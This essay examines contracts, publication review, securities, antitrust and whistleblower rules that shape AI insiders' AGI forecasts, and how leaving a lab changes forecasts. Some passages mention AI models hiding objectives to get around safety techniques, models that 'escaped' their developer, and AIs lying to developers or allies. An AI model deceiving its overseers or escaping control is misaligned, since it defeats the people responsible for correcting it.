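Almost no rules forbid people at AI companies from saying when they expect AGI. The constraints mostly affect other parts of a forecast, such as the evidence behind a date, criticism of the company's conduct and predictions about its business. Contracts and internal review restrict staff more than chief executives, while securities and antitrust law mainly restrict companies and the people who speak for them. Former employees are free of some of these limits but still bound by others, and they often take on new ones.

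### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

People who join a leading AI company sign a confidentiality agreement. It typically protects training methods, unreleased results and plans for new data centres, and it continues after they leave. It doesn't normally stop them from giving opinions about the future. For example, in November 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo gave a median estimate of about four years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, in a public discussion on the forum LessWrong.

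A company and its employees may disagree about whether an AGI date is confidential. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, he said he had written a document about safety and security, removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was hardly a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given its superalignment team four years from mid-2023 to finish its work. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised internally did not lead to his dismissal.

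Someone who signs a non-disparagement clause promises not to criticise the company, which directly restricts the opinions they can publish. Until May 2024 OpenAI included such a clause in the release agreement it gave to departing staff. Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) and in a second article based on leaked documents. Employees received much of their pay as equity that vested, meaning they earned it in stages over several years. OpenAI's documents let it cancel even vested equity if someone left without signing the release. Anyone who signed it could never criticise the company and could not reveal that the agreement existed. Some departing employees had seven days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its occasional share sales, which were almost the only way to turn the equity into cash.

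Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* valued it at about $1.7 million. 80,000 Hours describes the amount he risked as millions of dollars.

OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of Piper's first article. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the provision and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he was still responsible for them. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, and released former employees from the ban on criticizing the company unless it had also agreed not to criticize them.

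Because OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed one. Silence from someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of what that person thought.

Anthropic had also used such clauses, though on milder terms. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone with safety concerns.

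A ban on criticism affects only part of a forecast. A former employee who predicts that OpenAI will deceive the government or lose control of its models is probably disparaging the company, but one who only predicts AGI in 2027 is not. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives the company that does these things a fictional name, but that might not have reassured a former employee who stood to lose most of their family's savings.

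### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at a leading lab.

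They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems that they have little obligation to share, which leaves employees as some of the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

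- no contracts that ban criticism over risks, and no use of vested pay to punish it
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- freedom for current and former staff to raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

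The third principle would cover most forecasts. The fourth is harder for a company to accept because each employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed, and a leak meant to warn the public could also help a competitor build the dangerous system sooner. But a company could follow the other three and still keep its most alarming evidence private.

### Publication review

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, gave publishing limits as one of his reasons for resigning in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less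 biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry. In the same post, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Brundage doesn't describe a ban on publishing, but a paper that needs approval from people concerned with law, publicity, policy and product launches can get stuck even if none of them wants to suppress it.

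In December 2025, Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, citing four people familiar with the matter. When the economist Tom Cunningham left the company that September, he described in a parting message to colleagues a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was the one putting AI into the world. OpenAI defended its economists' work as rigorous.

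Yet three months before Cunningham left, Altman had predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that whole classes of jobs would disappear. A chief executive can publish a grim prediction on his own blog and add reassurances. An economist's measurements are harder to soften, and a newspaper or a senator can quote them against the company.

Google DeepMind restricted publication for commercial reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" research into generative AI, which is a long delay when forecasters update their AGI dates every quarter.

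Some people hold back even when no rule requires it. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, who led work on OpenAI's mission, publicly objected to the company's subpoenas to nonprofits critical of it, and began by saying that this was "possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI made him its chief futurist four months later. His fear may have been exaggerated, but more junior colleagues could reasonably share it.

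### The quiet period

A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time must also follow rules about what it says during the "quiet period". Securities Lawyer 101 (2025) divides this period into three phases. The company must not offer the shares before it publicly files its registration statement. It has more freedom from then until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declares the statement effective. For about 25 days after that, sellers must still give buyers the prospectus, which describes the company and its risks.

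Regulators interpret "offer" very broadly. The law firm Gibson Dunn warns clients in *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) that the SEC may object even to statements about the growth of the company's industry. A forecast that AI will soon do most intellectual work is arguably such a statement. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Talk Is Cheap — Until It Tanks Your IPO* (2026), a company can usually continue its ordinary factual communications if they match its past practice and leave out the share offering, its valuation and any growth projections. Amodei had been publishing essays about AI since 2024, so he could point to past practice, but a long essay full of predictions is very different from a routine product notice.

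Advisers disagree about whom the IPO quiet period restricts. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, by a former bank employee who holds an indirect stake in Anthropic, applies the limits only to the company and its underwriters. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises managers, other employees, directors and large investors to follow them too, because regulators may attribute an affiliate's statement to the company. A cautious company would follow the law firm's advice, which makes the amount that people at Anthropic published during 2026 more remarkable.

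| Date in 2026 | Phase | What Anthropic or its people published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Before public filing | A brief notice of a confidential draft filing |
| Early June | Before public filing | Support for a pause, if several leading labs in several countries also stopped |
| 17 August | Before public filing | Annualised revenue above $65 billion, with no projection |
| September | Before public filing | Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone |
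| September | Before public filing | Amodei's first pacing essay |
| 26 October | Filing made public | The prospectus |
| 19 November | First day of trading | Amodei's television interview about pacing |
| 30 November | 11 days after trading began | Amodei's second pacing essay |

Comparing the first two rows shows what the rules do. In its June notice, Anthropic cited the SEC rule that lets a company mention a planned offering, and said it had not yet set the price or number of shares. Days later, it published its views on whether the whole industry should stop. Fortune (2026) noted that some people questioned the timing.

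Financial Samurai also describes a safe harbour for statements a company makes more than 30 days before filing, as long as they don't mention the offering. Anthropic published its prospectus about six weeks after Amodei's September essay, so the essay came out early enough to meet the 30-day condition. But State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that people at the time expected the filing in late September, so he probably wasn't relying on the safe harbour.

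Securities law has separate rules for predictions. Under a 1995 federal law, a listed company has considerable protection from lawsuits over a failed prediction if it identified the statement as a prediction and explained what could go wrong. This protection doesn't apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company is not liable for a sincere opinion in a registration statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable, however, if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that would make a reasonable investor see it differently.

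A chief executive can publish an honest forecast, but it is riskier to publish a confident one while withholding contrary evidence from inside the company. He can avoid this risk by disclosing the evidence or by keeping his claims vague, and most lawyers would approve vague claims more readily than disclosure.

This explains little of Altman's vagueness. OpenAI had lawyers working on its own listing by September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), but Altman's posts already gave no probabilities two years earlier.

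### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it is legally liable for that description. The risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages to describe its risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's.

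Companies list every risk they can think of because investors can sue over one they left out, so the length of the filing's list of risks is a poor measure of candour. Financial Samurai predicted before the filing came out that its scariest sentences would be there because a lawyer wanted them.

The wording is more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that the company acknowledges exists among its own people. Anthropic also told investors that:

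- its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models
- its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophic incident

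The admission about measuring alignment is probably more than boilerplate, because it is specific to Anthropic, reflects badly on the product and resembles what Pachocki wrote about OpenAI's monitoring seven weeks earlier.

State of AI predicted in September that Anthropic would describe the risk of extinction as ordinary business risks such as regulation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The prediction was about half right. Ortutay quotes a passage in which models developing too fast for adequate safeguards could ultimately harm "our business", but other passages explicitly mention the risk to humanity.

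In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would give up for safety. He concluded from the filing that Anthropic would host evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed a training run on its own initiative. The company may have changed its mind. But if Mowshowitz is right about the tone, a prospectus can understate both the danger and the company's willingness to act on it, since investors might dislike either.

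### Why commercial pressure works in both directions

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It has an obvious reason to predict that powerful AI is close, because investors pay for growth and a long delay would leave it with enormous bills.

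Warnings can serve the same purpose. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the old accusation that Anthropic practises "doom marketing", which means advertising a product by calling it dangerously good. State of AI accepts that talk of extinction has helped Anthropic stand out from its competitors, but doubts that anyone staged the September warnings, because no bank preparing a huge share sale would want the company's head of alignment science to say it has no plan for superintelligence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that company leaders' talk of superintelligence might well contain a lot of marketing hype, but that many of their researchers believe it.

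Customers and governments want reassurance. A hospital won't buy software that its maker expects to lose control of, and legislators may restrict a product if they hear it could cause human extinction. The government can also punish a company for its positions. Nolan reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

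Investors reward forecasts of early dates and great power, while customers and regulators reward forecasts of low risk. These pressures affect different parts of a forecast, so a company can satisfy both, most conveniently by predicting that AI will soon be immensely powerful and that its own version will be safe.

Amodei came close to the convenient forecast on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he compared recent progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles per hour and could now do 200. He suggested driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain to build the models properly. That would still be 50% faster than before, which could reassure shareholders. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026) reports that he also said an obsession with safety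 had been "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start". But he has also published an estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which fits the convenient forecast much less well.

Anthropic's share price on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second pacing essay, is weaker evidence of how investors reacted to the essay than the headlines suggested. The shares closed 15.86% higher that Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). But they had also gained 10.98% on the Friday, before the essay came out, so well over a third of the roughly 29% two-day gain (1.1098 × 1.1586 = 1.286) preceded it. The Nasdaq also rose 1.45% on the Monday. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. Some buyers may have liked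 the essay, while others probably thought the shares were cheap. The price shows only that investors did not severely punish Amodei for announcing a delay.

Even if they had, they could not easily have replaced him. Mowshowitz explains that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Shareholders can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, but they have little power to stop a chief executive from publishing a forecast they dislike.

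### Antitrust and consumer protection

Competitors who agree to restrict output can break American antitrust law even if they mean well. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

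The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone. Companies are also largely free to lobby together for new laws, including laws that reduce competition. It is therefore fairly safe for executives to forecast danger or ask for legislation, but riskier to announce that they will slow down if their rivals do the same.

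A lawyer might advise Amodei to describe the danger at length but say less about what his company would do if others joined a slowdown, because regulators could treat such a statement as an invitation to collude. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case of this kind in 2006 against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had used a call with analysts to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only major competitor, and Valassis settled. Unlike Valassis, Amodei can give a public safety reason for discussing a joint slowdown, but a lawyer who remembered the case might still be cautious.

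Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With that guidance, executives would at least know what they could safely say.

The FTC also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can act against claims and omissions that mislead customers, so an executive takes more legal risk by promising that a product is safe than by warning that it might not be. The subpoenas may also discourage employees from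 writing down their worst expectations, even for colleagues, because investigators could read their messages.

### What still binds people who leave

People who leave an AI company are no longer subject to its publication review or to most securities limits, but they must still keep its confidential information secret. After resigning from OpenAI, Kokotajlo said he was not completely free to speak, because he had avoided taking on further obligations but was still bound by the agreement he signed when he joined. Former insiders can therefore publish their conclusions about a company more freely than the evidence for them.

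Former employees also depend on people who still work at AI companies. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that security staff at these companies had told him Chinese intelligence had probably already penetrated their systems. A forecaster who exposed such sources would soon have no sources left. Outside evaluators face a more formal version of this problem, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions. When Brundage left OpenAI, he discussed funding, computing credits and early access to models with the company. He had not decided whether to accept, because any of these could compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

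Funders and audiences also put pressure on forecasters, though less openly. Most donors to AI safety groups already believe the danger is serious and fairly near. A nonprofit that decided AGI was 40 years away would probably find it harder to raise money and much harder to get its director onto popular podcasts.

A former employee's new business can restrict what they publish more than their old job did. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund, and a forecast is worth more to an investor before others hear it. Sutskever's company has secrets to protect. Both may tell the public less than they could have as independent researchers.

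Jacob Coxon had fewer ties than any of the others. State of AI reports that he left the AI industry when he resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research. He has no product to sell or employer to protect, but he also no longer has access to the evidence. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios AI could be out of control by the end of 2027.

### Which disclosures the law protects

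California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers at companies training the largest AI models. It covers employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

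Such an employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The company must not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If its revenue is above $500 million a year, it must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates.

Very few published forecasts would qualify for the act's protection. A statement like "I expect superintelligence in 2027" does not identify a specific danger from the employer's activities. A pretraining researcher like Coxon, or an economist like Cunningham, would probably not have a job the act covers. Hubinger probably does, and his remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence comes closer to describing a danger. But he made it to the public, which is not on the act's list of recipients. He would have had clearer protection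 if he had sent the same words to the attorney general.

SB 53 bans AI companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. This means an executive can't give a reassuring estimate that contradicts what the company knows. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong is allowed.

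Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company sold shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It now covers an Anthropic employee who believes the prospectus hides a serious danger from investors and reports this to one of them. Like SB 53, it does not protect an employee who publishes the concern in a blog post.

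The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former workers who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from making people sign these rights away. This would address the main complaint in the Right to Warn letter, that workers are not protected when they report dangers that break no law. But the bill would protect only reports made to the authorities, Congress or an employer, not to the public. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

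## Does leaving a company change what people forecast?

Leaving an AI company seems to change how bluntly people talk about it more than what they expect from AI. The evidence is thin, because few people have published comparable forecasts before and after leaving. A gap between the forecasts of former employees and executives could also have several causes at once.

### Four explanations

One possible cause of the difference is *constraint on speech*. People inside the companies may expect the same future as people outside but say less about it, because of contracts, lawyers or worries about their careers. Another is *motivated belief*, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them. An executive racing to build AI has a reason to think it can be safe, and the director of a nonprofit that warns about AI has a reason to think the warning is still needed.

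*Selection* can make the forecasts of those who leave differ from the forecasts of those who stay, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 20 put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and 80 put it at 10%. If half of the worried ones resign, the leavers' average is 50% and the average among those who stay is about 14%. That gap could be mistaken for an effect of leaving. Promotion can also separate people by their existing views if hopeful people rise faster.

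The last is *different information*. Staff use models months before the public does, and what a former employee knows goes out of date.

| Explanation | What should happen when someone leaves | What should be true of people who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on speech | Their public forecast changes within weeks, their private one doesn't | They are gloomier in private than in public |
| Motivated belief | Their views drift over months or years towards their new interests | They say the same in private, and are most hopeful where evidence is weakest |
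| Selection | Very little | Their views before joining predict who stays |
| Different information | Little at first, then a growing gap | The gap narrows when the company publishes its evidence |

### The same people at different times

Kokotajlo has the longest forecasting record. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, and called it his median future. Like *AI 2027*, it goes year by year, but it stops before AI takes over AI research. In one episode, researchers ask AIs trained on the board game Diplomacy whether they will betray their allies. The AIs often lie, and nobody minds because the game rewards lying. An AI that lies to its developers is central to *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo was clearly thinking about that problem before he worked at OpenAI.

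Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast changed most before he joined OpenAI. By the AI Futures Project's own record, his median for AGI moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November and 2029 in August 2021, all before OpenAI hired him. It moved to 2027 in December 2022, while he worked there, was still 2027 when he left in 2024, and moved back to 2028 in early 2025. This pattern fits selection, since he already expected AGI soon when he joined, better than it fits an effect of leaving. The move to 2027 may reflect what he saw inside the company, but ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, and many outsiders changed their dates too.

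Altman's public views changed much more, and for most of that time he was in the same job. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and wrote two posts called *Machine intelligence*. In the first, he explained that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being evil, because it might not care about people and might use the resources they depend on for some other goal. In the second, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested, among other things, that self-improving software should need human intervention before each new iteration, which is close to what Amodei proposed in November 2026. Amodei had read drafts of the 2015 posts, and Altman singled him out in the acknowledgements.

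*The Gentle Singularity* mentions neither the danger nor the safeguard. Motivated belief would explain the omission well, since Altman had spent most of the intervening decade building what he had feared. Constraint would explain it too. But he was also running OpenAI when he signed the statement on extinction in 2023 and when he asked for limits in late 2026. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares by then, so he probably had at least as much reason to sound calm as when he wrote the essay in 2025.

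New evidence explains that last change better, because the change came after his own company's models escaped. New evidence might also explain some of the earlier softening. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that mostly did what they were asked, which no one would have expected from reading the 2015 posts.

Some people stay calm about AI after leaving. Karpathy's long timeline is one example. Yann LeCun dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and he didn't change his mind after leaving at the end of 2025 to start his own company. His opinion that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence also helps promote that company, which is trying a different approach, but he held it long before he started the company.

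### The letter from serving staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

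The AI workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. By 2 August it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) noticed Sutskever's among them. A copy of the first day's list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named signatories and 267 (about 24%) listed only as "Anonymous" with their employer. At least one well-known OpenAI employee appears under his online pseudonym, "roon", though he said he had signed with his real name and the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

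Two years earlier, all four serving OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter had hidden their names. Signing the 2026 letter didn't mean defying an employer, so it doesn't show that staff had become much freer to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Amodei signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence about what happens to someone who attacks their own company. The 267 anonymous signatories may have feared their managers or online abuse, or may have had no particular fear.

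In a letter from February 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* (2026) reports. This letter is a better test because the signers were asking their employers to risk offending a very large customer.

The personal comments under the July letter also suggest that employees can voice alarm. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a third OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, as saying that he used to wish big improvements in training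 were easier to find and now "kind of" wishes they were harder to find.

Serving staff can also give dates. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted that people and AI working together would make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, that companies led by AI would earn millions within 18 months, and that two-legged robots would assist workers within two years. All three predictions can be checked by May 2028. He also thought AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026).

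The letter is much milder than the comments. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused it of understating the danger. He thinks that calling a good outcome "not guaranteed" hides a dispute among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is too soft, but doubts that a stronger text could have attracted as many senior people. He is probably right, because a joint statement has to satisfy its most cautious signatories. Its mildness is therefore weak evidence of what the others believe.

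### Who signs, who stays and who goes

The letter provides some evidence of selection between companies. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
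| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, though Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say so to fit in. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products, and then joined Anthropic. Worried people who leave one lab often join another, where they count as serving staff.

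The rates could differ for more mundane reasons. LinkedIn's totals are rough, the letter may have circulated more widely at Anthropic, and people may sign more readily when their chief executive already has. The letter was only a day old that evening, so the fact that more than 90% of Anthropic's staff hadn't signed isn't evidence that they were unconcerned.

The kind of people a company attracts and keeps can also change. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that built itself around the fear of AI ending humanity, is now worth $1 trillion, and is losing allies who helped build it. If new recruits join for the shares and earlier ones leave, the average opinion at Anthropic will become more hopeful even if no individual changes their mind.

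Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, six weeks before he resigned in protest. He was already worried then, and his public position changed mainly in that he later blamed his employer. The constraints on criticizing an employer while working there explain that change well enough. Worry alone doesn't explain why he left, though, because Hubinger signed the same letter and was still at Anthropic in September when he gave his estimate for human extinction.

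Motivated belief is the hardest of the four to detect because even the person who holds the belief can't see the motive. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei "has to take this position" that careful work can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That may be true, but Amodei could also have chosen the strategy because he already believed it would work.

Kokotajlo's forecasts may also be influenced by his interests, since his nonprofit gets attention when people are frightened. But in new probabilities published after the July letter, he gave noticeably better odds that the world would handle AI well. This is only weak evidence against motivated belief, because his team's plan also looks less far-fetched if the world is more willing to slow down.

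### What Anthropic's staff expect

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August of that year. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

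The two samples differ in quality. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes the differences. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees, from every department, and didn't weight their answers.

Adults also had a "don't know" option that staff lacked, though staff could skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose it, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. If the same range applies to the Nobel question, only about 31% to 34% of all the adults said yes. The figure also isn't very stable, since it rose from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult asked a new sample in September.

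About 24% of Anthropic's staff answered, based on Trask's LinkedIn count. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. But even if only half of those who didn't answer expected a Nobel-level discovery, the figure for the whole company would be about 60%, still well above the public's. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is unknown.

Constraints on staff don't explain the difference, because staff gave the bolder answers. Each of the other explanations could account for it. Employees own shares that will be worth more if AI is powerful, people who expect powerful AI apply to work on it, and staff see far more of it than anyone else does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week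 to read everything their agents wrote.

Sacher and colleagues favour experience with AI as the explanation. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to reason similarly about unemployment but start from different experiences with AI.

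But they also largely agreed about what AI can do today. If secret knowledge of unreleased models were the main cause of their disagreement, one would expect them to disagree about current capabilities too. They disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and a person could have held a view on that before working at a lab.

Expertise in AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people share a lab's expectations. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports a study in which the average expert expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Knowing AI well doesn't always make people afraid of it, either. Wiblin describes Pew Research Center surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic about it than the public. But Axios wrote in September 2026 that most people found AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build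 it or use it obsessively worried that it could destroy humanity. Whether AI will be powerful and whether it will be good are different questions, and the survey of Anthropic's staff is mostly about the first.

Some of Anthropic's staff surveys are far weaker than this one. The survey behind its February risk report covered only 16 employees, and METR noted that one of them had never directly answered a key question about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

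Anthropic could easily test whether its employees' forecasts reflect who joins the company or what they experience there by polling recruits on their first day and again a year later. If 91% already expect a Nobel-level discovery when they arrive, their work there didn't convince them.

Something close to a natural experiment has occurred for forecasts of dates. When METR published evidence from inside Anthropic in November 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast within five days, as the information explanation predicts. There has been no similar change in the gap between Kokotajlo's 70% and Amodei's 10–25%. METR measured the speed of research, which reveals little about whether a superhuman AI would turn on people.

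### What happened to stock analysts

Economists have studied a similar problem with much better data. An investment bank that sells a company's new shares, called the *underwriter*, often employs analysts who publish forecasts about that company. The bank could lose a client if its analysts publish a harsh forecast. Analysts at other banks face less of this risk.

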